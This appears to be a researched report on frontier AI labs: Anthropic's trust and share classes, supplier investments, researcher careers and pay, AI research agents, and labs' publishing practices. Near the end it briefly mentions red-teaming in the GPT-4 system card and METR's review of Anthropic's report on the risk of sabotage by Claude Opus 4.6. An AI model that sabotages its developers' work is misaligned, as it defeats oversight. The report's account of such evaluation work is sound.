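Anthropic's founders incorporated it as a public benefit corporation in 2021. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company thought this was not enough because that legal form does not make directors answer to anyone outside the company who is affected by their decisions.

Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to weigh the public benefit. They need to hold 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Going public therefore made such a suit possible for many more of Anthropic's shareholders, since 2% of a company worth $1.5 trillion is $30 billion. The suit would still be hard to win, because the directors need only have made an informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve.

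Anthropic's additional safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The trust holds a single special share, which lets it elect four of Anthropic's seven directors.

Investors could not vote the trustees out, but the trust's majority on the board has depended on the trust filling its seats. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, reviewed the company's certificate of incorporation in October 2026, before the listing. One of the trust's directors had resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him, so for at least four months it lacked the majority it was entitled to. The trust had chosen three of the remaining directors and shareholders had elected the other three, and the certificate gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the deciding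 vote in a tie.

Anthropic added another layer of control when it prepared to sell shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public version of its listing document, sets out five classes of stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Amazon and Google are among the holders of the non-voting class.

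| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including directors the trust does not choose | No |
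| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' share separates control from ownership almost completely. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake in Anthropic, but neither those gifts nor issuing more stock would weaken the group's vote. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in their joint company. Anthropic told prospective buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that shareholders vote on.

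The trust has no expiry date, so its influence should grow as the founders leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. An outsider would need several elections to replace the whole board. For now, Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's usual rules to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors.

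Accounts differ on how much the trust can do beyond choosing directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. The certificate that loops read requires Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and loops presumes that the trust would respond through its directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), from the newsletter Popular AI, reports that the S-1 gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Choosing directors is the trust's best-documented power, but a director it appoints still has to persuade a majority of the board.

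Mowshowitz also concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He considers the trust good for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Its membership in October 2026 somewhat supports that view. One of the five seats was empty, and the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. All have experience of institutions or of science, but none made a career in AI safety.

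Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 on 1 June, the same month as OpenAI. It published the first full version in October and added third-quarter results on 2 November. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each. It sold about 956 million of them itself, for about $79 billion, and existing shareholders sold the rest. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the $81.3 billion total was a record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX, the parent of xAI, raised in June.

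Shares opened the next day at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The lack of voting power evidently did not deter buyers. Anthropic's own proceeds, plus its cash and credit at the end of September, would cover about a quarter of its stated commitments.

### When suppliers invest in their customers

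Some of the largest investors in frontier labs also sell them chips or cloud computing. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia's chips. The same month, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud services. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, alongside $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank.

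Amazon has backed Anthropic since 2023 and supplies it with its own chips. *Anthropic's S-1*, an article from the private-share marketplace Augment, puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, including sums that depend on milestones. Google invests in Anthropic and rents it chips while competing with it through Gemini. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix have also bought stakes in Anthropic.

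Investing in a lab can be attractive for a chip supplier. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, the lab spends it all on the chip maker's products, and those chips cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker has paid $3 billion, before tax and overheads, for a stake priced at $10 billion, and the lab has its chips without having to raise cash elsewhere. If the lab succeeds, it will probably order more chips, and the supplier will profit from both the orders and its shares.

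There is a reasonable case for such deals. A supplier knows what computing power costs and can see how heavily a lab uses it, so it may judge the lab better than an ordinary investor could. A supplier with a stake in the lab may also be willing to build capacity that it would not otherwise risk building for a young company with no credit history. The lab gets a supplier with an interest in its survival, which matters when chips are scarce.

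But the same transaction can make demand look stronger than it is. In the example, the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales that were paid for with its own money. If outside customers then buy less AI than the lab expected, the chip maker loses future orders and its stake in the lab loses value. Telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had a similar problem around 2000, after they lent customers money to buy their equipment and the customers could not repay it. Unlike a loan, an equity stake does not require repayments that could bankrupt the customer, though a fixed contract to buy computing power might still do so.

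The gains can also be circular. Augment cites a Fortune report that roughly half of the recent AI profit gains at Amazon and Google came from marking up the value of their Anthropic holdings. Those gains depended on what the next private investor would pay, and in some rounds that investor was another supplier. Since November 2026 a public market has set the price instead, which is a better check, although a market can also be wrong.

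A supplier can influence a lab without having voting rights. In a January 2025 report on the partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google with OpenAI and Anthropic, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission found that the labs had to spend much of the money they received on their partner's cloud, and that the partners received technical and business information that rivals lacked. Anthropic has reduced its dependence on any single supplier by buying from several, and it is developing dedicated infrastructure called Anthropic Direct. OpenAI also reduced its dependence by ending Microsoft's right of first refusal.

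### Labs that raise money before they have a product

Several well-known researchers have raised very large sums without a product to sell. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Its founders wrote that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, and that until then the company would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". It raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion.

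Mira Murati, who briefly replaced Altman during the same crisis, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a $12 billion valuation. In 2026 David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, raised about $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun left Meta to start, raised just over $1 billion to develop world models. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that the company was starting with fundamental research and would not have a product within months.

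Investors will evidently still pay for research without early revenue, at least when the researcher is famous. But these rounds total about $7.1 billion, which would cover Anthropic's operating expenses for only about five weeks at its third-quarter rate. A lab with $1 billion can try an idea that needs fewer chips, or test one on a small scale, but it cannot train and serve a model like Claude or Gemini for long.

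We also cannot judge how patient investors are from a company's lack of a product. Thinking Machines began selling access to Tinker, a tool for customising models, less than three months after announcing its $2 billion round. Nvidia invested in Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs, and a chip maker can benefit from a customer's experiments even if the customer never earns a profit. Other investors may expect a larger company to pay for the team if the research fails. Safe Superintelligence is the best test of investors' patience among the four because it has promised most explicitly to wait, and that test will come when it needs a cluster that its existing money cannot cover.

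### Which safeguards have held

The clearest constraint on funders so far came from state attorneys general. OpenAI and its investors had reasons to want a more conventional company, and OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general could have challenged the plan in court, and OpenAI changed it after talking to them. The outcome was a compromise, because investors could still get ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The constraint also depended on charity law, which would not have applied if OpenAI had started as a company.

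OpenAI's own safeguards have a weaker record. The profit cap never limited a payment, because OpenAI removed it before it had any profits to distribute. The board used its power to fire the chief executive once, but reinstated him within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him left the board. The foundation still has that power, but its current directors may be reluctant to use it after what happened to their predecessors.

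Anthropic's share classes already limit its funders' voting power. Amazon and Google cannot vote on directors or strategy, and buyers of Class A stock cannot outvote the founders. These rules apply automatically, so they do not depend on anyone's courage in a crisis. However, they protect the founders' judgment whether it is good or bad. If the founders decided to take more risk to keep up with OpenAI, their voting share would help them do it.

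The trust is supposed to guard against that, but it has not yet had to do so in public. It has appointed directors, as intended, but they are not known to have blocked anything the founders or a major investor wanted. Everyone may have agreed, disputes may have been settled in private, or the trustees may have preferred not to start one. Public benefit status is similarly untested, and a company can give it up. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had quietly done so in 2024.

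Anthropic's contracts could constrain it more than its shareholders do. If the founders and the trust agreed to hold back a profitable model for a year, no investor could outvote them, but Anthropic would still have to pay its suppliers for computing power without the revenue from that model.

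## Where do the researchers work now?

Most AI researchers in the US work outside universities, and most already did before ChatGPT. The two largest studies of their careers end too early to show what has happened since. Evidence for the years since 2022 comes mainly from reports about a few famous people and from the labs' own figures on how much research they now assign to AI agents.

### What US employment records show

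In their March 2026 Becker Friedman Institute paper, the economists Ufuk Akcigit, Craig Chikis, Emin Dinlersoz and Nathan Goldschlag followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. They matched researchers' publication records to US Census records of their employers and earnings. Someone counted as an AI researcher if they had published most in AI or a closely related field, such as computer vision.

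| Measure | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers working in industry | 48% (2001) | 68% (2019) |
| AI papers from industry | 27% | 32% |
| AI patents from industry | 86% | 95% |
| Top 1% pay, industry | $595,000 (2001) | $1.94 million (2021) |
| Top 1% pay, universities | $301,000 (2001) | $392,000 (2021) |

At the pay level that only one researcher in a hundred exceeds (the "top 1%"), industry paid about twice as much as universities in 2001 and about five times as much in 2021. The real gap was probably larger, because the records leave out unexercised share options and capital gains. Measured in 2015 dollars, average pay for AI academics fell by 22%, partly because the field's growth brought in more doctoral students and part-time teachers.

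Industry employed 68% of the researchers but produced only 32% of the papers. One reason is that the economists count someone as a researcher from their first paper onward, whatever job they take next, so the 68% includes some people who no longer do research. For example, a student who wrote two papers on computer vision and then became a software engineer at a bank is still counted.

The economists compared people who left a university for industry with those who moved between universities, matched by field, age and year. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year, relative to the comparison group, and obtaining 530% more patents. They also earned 63% more. Comparing movers with other movers removes some bias, since both groups had wanted a new job. But some people may go into industry because they are tired of writing papers, which could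 also explain the drop in publications. The two groups had similar publishing trends before they moved, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

These data all predate ChatGPT, so they can't show whether competition since its release has drawn researchers out of universities faster. The employment shares end in 2019, the pay figures end in 2021, and the comparison of movers covers job changes between 2004 and 2018.

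The economists find that young academics began moving more often to large, established companies in 2017, the year Google's researchers published the transformer. The share who did so each year rose from 2.6% to 3.8% by the end of the period, while the share moving to other firms stayed at 2.6%. The economists suggest that large companies were best placed to exploit the transformer because they already had the data and hardware to train large models. The definition of "established" may also have contributed to the rise, because it required a company to be about 20 years old. Google, founded in 1998, may have met it just as the numbers rose. Facebook, founded in 2004, would have been too young throughout the period.

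### How a conference paper leads to a job

Miserocchi and colleagues used a different source, the online professional profiles of 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. Among those who finished a PhD in 2005, about 5% worked at one of six big technology companies three years later, and 26% had tenure-track posts, the junior academic jobs that can become permanent. Among those who finished in 2020, 11% worked at one of the six companies after three years and 15% had tenure-track posts. The companies are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft, so the count leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic.

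Researchers with more AI papers are more likely to end up at these companies, but the papers may not be why they were hired. Able people write more papers, and the companies might have hired them anyway. People who hope to work at Google may also choose topics that Google likes. An ideal experiment would take researchers of equal ability and publish some of their papers at random.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) provides a rough substitute. Since 2017 it has made all its submissions public, including rejected ones, along with the referees' scores. Decisions are fairly predictable for papers with very high or very low scores, but for those in the middle they can depend on which editor handles the paper. Two students can therefore write papers of about the same quality and only one gets published.

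Miserocchi and colleagues compared accepted and rejected authors among about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. They gave more weight to rejected authors whose scores, backgrounds and job histories were similar to those of accepted authors. Among people not already at one of the six companies, acceptance raised the chance of working at one by about 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. For students and postdoctoral researchers, the effect reached 9.4 points after three years. The students who went to the companies were mostly men, while women whose papers were accepted became more likely to get a tenure-track job.

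This design can show that a publication causes companies to hire someone, at least if the two groups are as similar as they look. The Census study has no comparable group of people who missed out partly by luck. It records researchers who chose to move, and whatever led them to move may also have changed their work. In the ICLR comparison, accepted papers still scored about 0.4 points higher on average on the ten-point scale after the weighting, so better papers may explain a little of the effect.

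The design doesn't show that joining a company causes people to publish less. To study that, Miserocchi and colleagues also had to compare people who chose different jobs. Allowing for earlier output, researchers at the six companies published 57% fewer papers five years after moving than those who had taken tenure-track posts, and 46% fewer AI papers. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing from the public literature as a result. This could be too high, because the people who joined companies had been increasing their output unusually fast beforehand, perhaps to get hired.

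### Pay after 2022

Since ChatGPT's release, the most expensive hiring contests have been over people who already worked at another lab. In mid-2025, while Mark Zuckerberg was assembling Meta Superintelligence Labs, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told Meta staff that offers of that size were for a few senior posts and combined several kinds of pay. Soon after, the *New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta and then accepted about $250 million.

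Deitke's package is more than twenty times the top 1% level of 2021, even after adjusting for inflation. It is a poor guide to what most researchers earn, since newspapers report the largest offers and the Census figures cover thousands of people. But it could make sense for Meta. If a tenth of its maximum capital budget for 2026, or $14.5 billion, went to hardware for frontier research, an idea that made that hardware 1% more productive would be worth $145 million. A lab with a smaller cluster would gain less from the same idea, so the companies with the most chips can justify the highest pay.

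High pay did not always keep people. At least two of Meta's new recruits went back to OpenAI within weeks. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly turned down a package worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, a figure Meta disputed. He joined Meta that October anyway and left in 2026.

### Hiring a team without buying the company

Large companies have also paid start-ups for their people. In a licence-and-hire deal, a company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leading staff, but the start-up continues to exist. The payment figures below come from news reports.

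| Start-up | Hiring company | Date | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft | March 2024 | $650 million |
| Adept | Amazon | June 2024 | $330 million |
| Character.AI | Google | August 2024 | $2.7 billion |
| Windsurf | Google | July 2025 | $2.4 billion |

Mustafa Suleyman was Inflection's chief executive before he took over Microsoft AI, and most of the start-up's roughly 70 employees went with him. In deals like this, the start-up receives a licence fee, which it can use to repay investors, and the people who move negotiate their own pay.

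Licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its staff is usually faster than acquiring it. A company that buys a large start-up normally has to notify competition authorities and wait, whereas a non-exclusive licence and new hires may not trigger a review. But in 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring from Inflection did count as a merger, then cleared it because it did not expect serious harm to competition.

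When another company hires a start-up's leaders without buying the start-up, the employees who stay behind can do badly. OpenAI had agreed to buy the coding start-up Windsurf for about $3 billion, but the deal collapsed, and Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers. Most of the staff stayed behind, and three days later Cognition, another start-up, bought what was left of the company. People often accept lower pay at a start-up in return for shares that might become valuable if someone buys it. If a larger company can hire the founders without buying the start-up, those shares are less likely to become valuable, and a job at a large lab looks better.

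Google also found that such a deal may not keep the person it was meant to bring in. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, helped build an early chatbot at Google and left in 2021, frustrated that the company was slow to commercialise it. He co-founded Character.AI, and the $2.7 billion deal brought him back to help lead Gemini, but he stayed for less than two years.

### Why Shazeer and Jumper left Google

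On 18 June 2026 Shazeer announced that he was joining OpenAI. Within 48 hours John Jumper announced that he was going to Anthropic. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis for AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Google's shares fell more than 5% the following Monday. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the fall to the news.

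Neither man had publicly explained his decision when Kahn wrote about it that week. Kahn thought money was an unlikely reason. Shazeer had probably made hundreds of millions of dollars from the Character.AI deal, and Google had been giving its most valued researchers special stock awards that they could collect sooner than usual. Kahn had interviewed Jumper many times and did not think pay was his main concern. Kahn's opinion is informed, but a journalist's impression is weak evidence of someone's motives.

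The prospect of a share listing is harder to dismiss as a motive. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list, so a researcher joining either could expect to sell shares before long, and those shares might rise much faster than Google's. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what Jumper received, but a new recruit with $10 million of its shares at the offer price would have had $13.4 million on paper when trading opened in November.

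Access to computing power explains these two moves less well. As a leader of Gemini, Shazeer must have had a better claim on Google's chips than almost anyone. Chips do matter to recruits. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that the researchers he was hiring asked for as many chips as possible and few people to manage. But access to chips probably better explains why researchers leave universities for labs than why they leave Google for OpenAI.

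Kahn suspected that Jumper saw a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic than at DeepMind, which was increasingly tied to products. Anthropic's chief executive had recently said that the company would do more biology. Current and former employees also told Kahn that Google was bureaucratic and risk-averse. Shazeer had reportedly made much the same complaint before he left the first time. *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, blames the departures on a mismatch between Google's advertising business and its AI mission. It also notes that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had joined Anthropic in May.

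When several labs can each make a researcher rich, pay matters less in choosing between them. In a May 2025 report, before Meta's largest offers, the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. Anthropic had also kept a larger share of its recent hires than Meta had. Pay matters more in the choice between a lab and a university, where the difference can be life-changing.

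A listing may also encourage people to leave. Palazzolo points out in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that Anthropic's listing would make many of its staff millionaires or even billionaires. Staff who can sell their shares have less financial reason to stay and more money to start a competitor. Anthropic has been public for only a few weeks, so it is too early to know whether many will leave.

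### What universities can still do

An academic group can still train a model, but only a small one. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues reproduced the training of Pythia-1B, a language model with one billion parameters. Its developers had used 64 chips for three days. Khandelwal's team used more efficient methods and needed four chips for 18 days, less than half the total chip time. This helps a laboratory with four chips, but it would not make a frontier model affordable.

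Governments have tried to narrow the gap by providing shared computers. Isambard-AI, which opened to British researchers in 2025, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. That year, xAI had about 200,000 in a single cluster for its own use. In the United States, a federal task force proposed in 2023 to spend $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would together spend that much in about 31 hours at the top of their capital spending plans for 2026. A pilot of the resource began in 2024, partly with computing time that companies donated.

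Public schemes of this size can support experiments on models that companies have already trained, but they cannot give universities a frontier model. Academics increasingly do such experiments. If a company has released a model's weights, researchers can examine how the model works internally, retrain it, or remove parts to see what changes. If the model is closed, they can only send inputs and study the outputs, and the company can withdraw it. In March 2023, OpenAI gave a few days' notice that it would end access to Codex, an early code-writing model that about a hundred academic papers had used. After researchers protested, OpenAI kept the model available to them.

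The Becker Friedman Institute paper suggests that universities can still replicate results, build benchmarks and evaluate models independently, and that they are well placed to do long-term safety research, which companies may neglect. None of this work requires the largest computing clusters. But universities need to keep enough experienced people to do it, and an evaluator who depends on a company for access cannot be fully independent of that company.

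There is some sign that universities are keeping more of their new PhDs. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 reports a recent rise in new PhDs taking academic jobs, after nearly 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020. This could mean that academic careers have become more attractive, that companies are hiring fewer beginners, or that more graduates are taking temporary research posts while they look for something else.

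### AI agents as research staff

Labs have less need for junior researchers if software can do some of their work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures how much of the company's research its coding agents now do. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated over those months, so some of the improvement may come from better choices of task.

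The agents' performance varied a lot with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgment. The researchers looked at ideas behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra, and credited them to people, but said an agent had helped produce important insights for its successor.

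OpenAI already uses a large amount of agent labour. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), reported 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in mid-August. By October the average was 5.7 per researcher. An agent running for eight hours doesn't necessarily do a day's worth of useful research, so these figures don't show how much OpenAI's research capacity has grown. When OpenAI surveyed 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team to keep frontier agents for three months.

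Anthropic has let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assess whether its overall progress has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other labs' models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. As a result, academics can't use that evidence to check the conclusion.

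Agents that can repair failed experiments could give universities some of the engineering skill they lack. A small team with a good idea might gain more from them than a lab that already has hundreds of engineers. OpenAI is also giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to ChatGPT's most advanced models.

But this labour runs on computing power, which is what universities lack most. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. At October's rate, 250 working days would come to $600,000, about seven times the average pay of an AI academic in 2021. OpenAI pays only to run its own models, while a university without special access would pay the list price. Agents also let researchers run more experiments, which need chips of their own. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other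 obstacles shrink. If it is right, agents will probably widen the gap in research that needs large training runs, and may narrow it where a good experiment needs only a few chips.

Mathematics shows how this can look from outside the labs, because mathematicians need little equipment and AI systems have become very good at their work. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at MIT, ran an anonymous survey of 268 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 universities. Almost 70% said they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics, in answer to a question reproduced in Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026). Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* adds that 76.3% expected it to be harder to get an academic post.

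DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese account of the survey, reports that more than 60% of those who used AI in their research bought their own subscriptions, although over half of the users disliked working with it. About 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro, which doctoral students pay for out of their stipends. A year of Pro costs $2,400, the same as the median OpenAI researcher's agent use in a day. The real difference in use is smaller, because a subscription buys more than the same money would at list prices.

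The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and spread from there, so worried people may have been more likely to answer it and pass it on. It also measured intentions, which people do not always act on. A mathematician who gives up on an academic career won't necessarily join an AI lab, especially if the labs' own agents can already do much of a new recruit's work.

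## What do frontier labs publish and withhold?

Frontier labs publish much about what their models can do but very little about how they build them. OpenAI and Google both began sharing less about their methods within four months of ChatGPT's launch. By 2025, Google DeepMind was delaying some papers by six months.

### How the rules changed at OpenAI and Google

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer trained on public and licensed data and then tuned using human feedback. It gave no further details of the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

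One graph shows how carefully OpenAI kept those details out. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by fitting the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to results from much smaller models. Here L is the loss, C is the compute and c is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. The graph plots loss against compute for GPT-4 and the smaller models, but OpenAI rescaled the compute so that GPT-4's is 1. Readers can see that the prediction worked, but not how much compute GPT-4 needed.

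Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so widely. FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* quotes him as saying that AI would become so powerful that "it just does not make sense to open-source" it. The article also raises a possible legal motive, since companies might face claims over copyrighted material in their training data.

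Knowing how many chips trained GPT-4 would help a rival company much more than a criminal, because few criminals could afford the roughly $40 million that a run of that size cost. But Sutskever was worried about powerful AI spreading at all, and a rich rival is the most likely to spread it. Competition and safety were therefore both reasons to withhold the same details, and it is impossible to tell from the decision alone how much each one mattered.

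In February 2023 Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff at a quarterly meeting that researchers would share papers only after their work had become products. He said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. The *Washington Post* reported the rule that May in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, citing two anonymous people with knowledge of the meeting. In the remarks the article quoted, a Google spokesperson described the company's review process for AI launches, which dated from 2018, but neither confirmed nor denied the new rule on papers.

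People working on language models had found it harder to get papers approved since the code red of December 2022. Some employees feared others would now publish their discoveries first, or that Google could use the rule to suppress awkward papers, such as a 2020 study of the harms of large language models. Some researchers left over the restrictions. But Dean's announcement drew cheerful emoji on the meeting's live stream, and one employee said OpenAI had been "beating us at our own game".

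Brian Kihoon Lee, a researcher whom Google had laid off that January, explained in a blog post that publishing helps the whole field grow, which is good for a company that expects to share in the growth. In what Lee called "wartime mode", the company also has to consider how much its competitors gain.

The *Financial Times* revealed DeepMind's rules on publishing research in April 2025 after speaking to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers needed several approvals before publishing, and some papers on generative AI that DeepMind considered strategic had to wait six months. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that three of the former scientists said DeepMind was reluctant to release work that could help competitors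 or make Gemini look weak beside their models. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to advancing AI research while balancing this with its strategic and competitive interests.

Some papers were never published. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind also blocked papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems, in some cases to avoid seeming hostile. One scientist called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and some researchers left directly because of it. DeepMind acknowledged the policy change but said it still shared a lot of research.

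A six-month embargo could outlast the advantage it protects, since by Yann LeCun's account Facebook and Google had never been more than a few months apart on any one technique. Such an embargo would also have been unthinkable in 2014, when DeepMind rushed out its memory paper within days of Facebook's. A current DeepMind researcher quoted in Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper "for general use now".

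### What a lab can release

A lab can be open about one part of its work and secretive about another, so the table covers each part separately. The last column describes the labs that sell access to the most capable closed models.

| What a lab can release | Who gains most | Usual practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training method and architecture | Rivals and academics | Labs withhold most details for their main models |
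| Training data | Rivals, academics and copyright holders | Labs describe it in general terms |
| Weights | Academics, start-ups and customers with their own hardware | Labs withhold them for their best models, though many Chinese labs release theirs |
| Test results | Customers, regulators and the lab's sales staff | Labs publish results at release, on tests they have chosen |
| Safety findings | Other labs, outside researchers and the public | Labs publish some and keep some |
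| Scientific results made with AI | Scientists in the field concerned | Labs publish them, often quickly |

A lab gives up the most when it publishes its methods, because rivals can use them immediately. If an idea makes a large lab's chips slightly more productive, publishing it could save each competitor of that size about as much money as the idea saves the lab.

Smaller companies also publish selectively. Hemmadi reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, released the weights and training data of Aya, a language model that covers 101 languages. Cohere's research arm built Aya with thousands of independent researchers. Cohere used what it learned to improve a model that it sells, but it withheld proprietary data and some performance improvements for business and safety reasons.

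ServiceNow, a business software company, publishes less about technology it is building into products. When it does publish, it replaces its own data with public data, and it sometimes applies for patents first. Outsiders can repeat the published experiment but may learn little from it about the model customers use. Richard Socher of You.com thought a start-up should publish papers only once it was profitable.

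Sara Hooker, who ran Cohere's research arm, argued that this secrecy had already slowed progress outside the companies. Open language models were fairly close to the closed ones, she said, because developers began work on them while labs were still publishing. Models that also handle images and sound arrived after labs had started to share less, and the open versions were much further behind. This difference gives her argument some support, but these models also need different data, and the companies with the largest collections of video and images would have had an advantage even if everyone had published.

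### What system cards and blog posts tell a reader

Most frontier models now come with a system card, in which the developer describes the model's abilities, tests and risks. It serves a different purpose from a research paper. Google's 2018 paper on BERT gave the model's number of layers and parameters, named the two text collections used to train it and reported that training took four days. Another group could build a similar model from this description, but the paper contained almost nothing about how people might misuse one.

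The GPT-4 system card covered much of what the BERT paper had left out, including bias, disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity and the spread of weapons. It also described how outside specialists had tried to provoke harmful behavior from the model. GPT-4's users needed this information more than BERT's did, because BERT was mainly a tool for other researchers, while GPT-4 was a product that anyone could ask for dangerous advice.

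A system card is much harder to check than a paper because the reader can't rebuild the model. OpenAI reported that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of tests, had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, so it left out the BIG-bench results. If OpenAI hadn't disclosed this, a reader without access to the data would have had great difficulty discovering it.

The developer also chooses how much to include. Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, after releasing a public preview of the model. British lawmakers complained in a letter, reported by Fortune (2025), that the card lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations". Google would not confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had taken part in testing the model. A Google DeepMind spokesperson defended the company.

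Longer risk reports can have gaps too. Anthropic removed five passages from one report before publication, but METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had a version that included them when it wrote its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR also had a draft of Anthropic's internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. It again worked from an unredacted copy when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and it discussed the redactions in its review (METR, 2026). Outside readers can't judge the missing passages, but they can learn from these reviews whether someone who has seen them thinks the argument holds.

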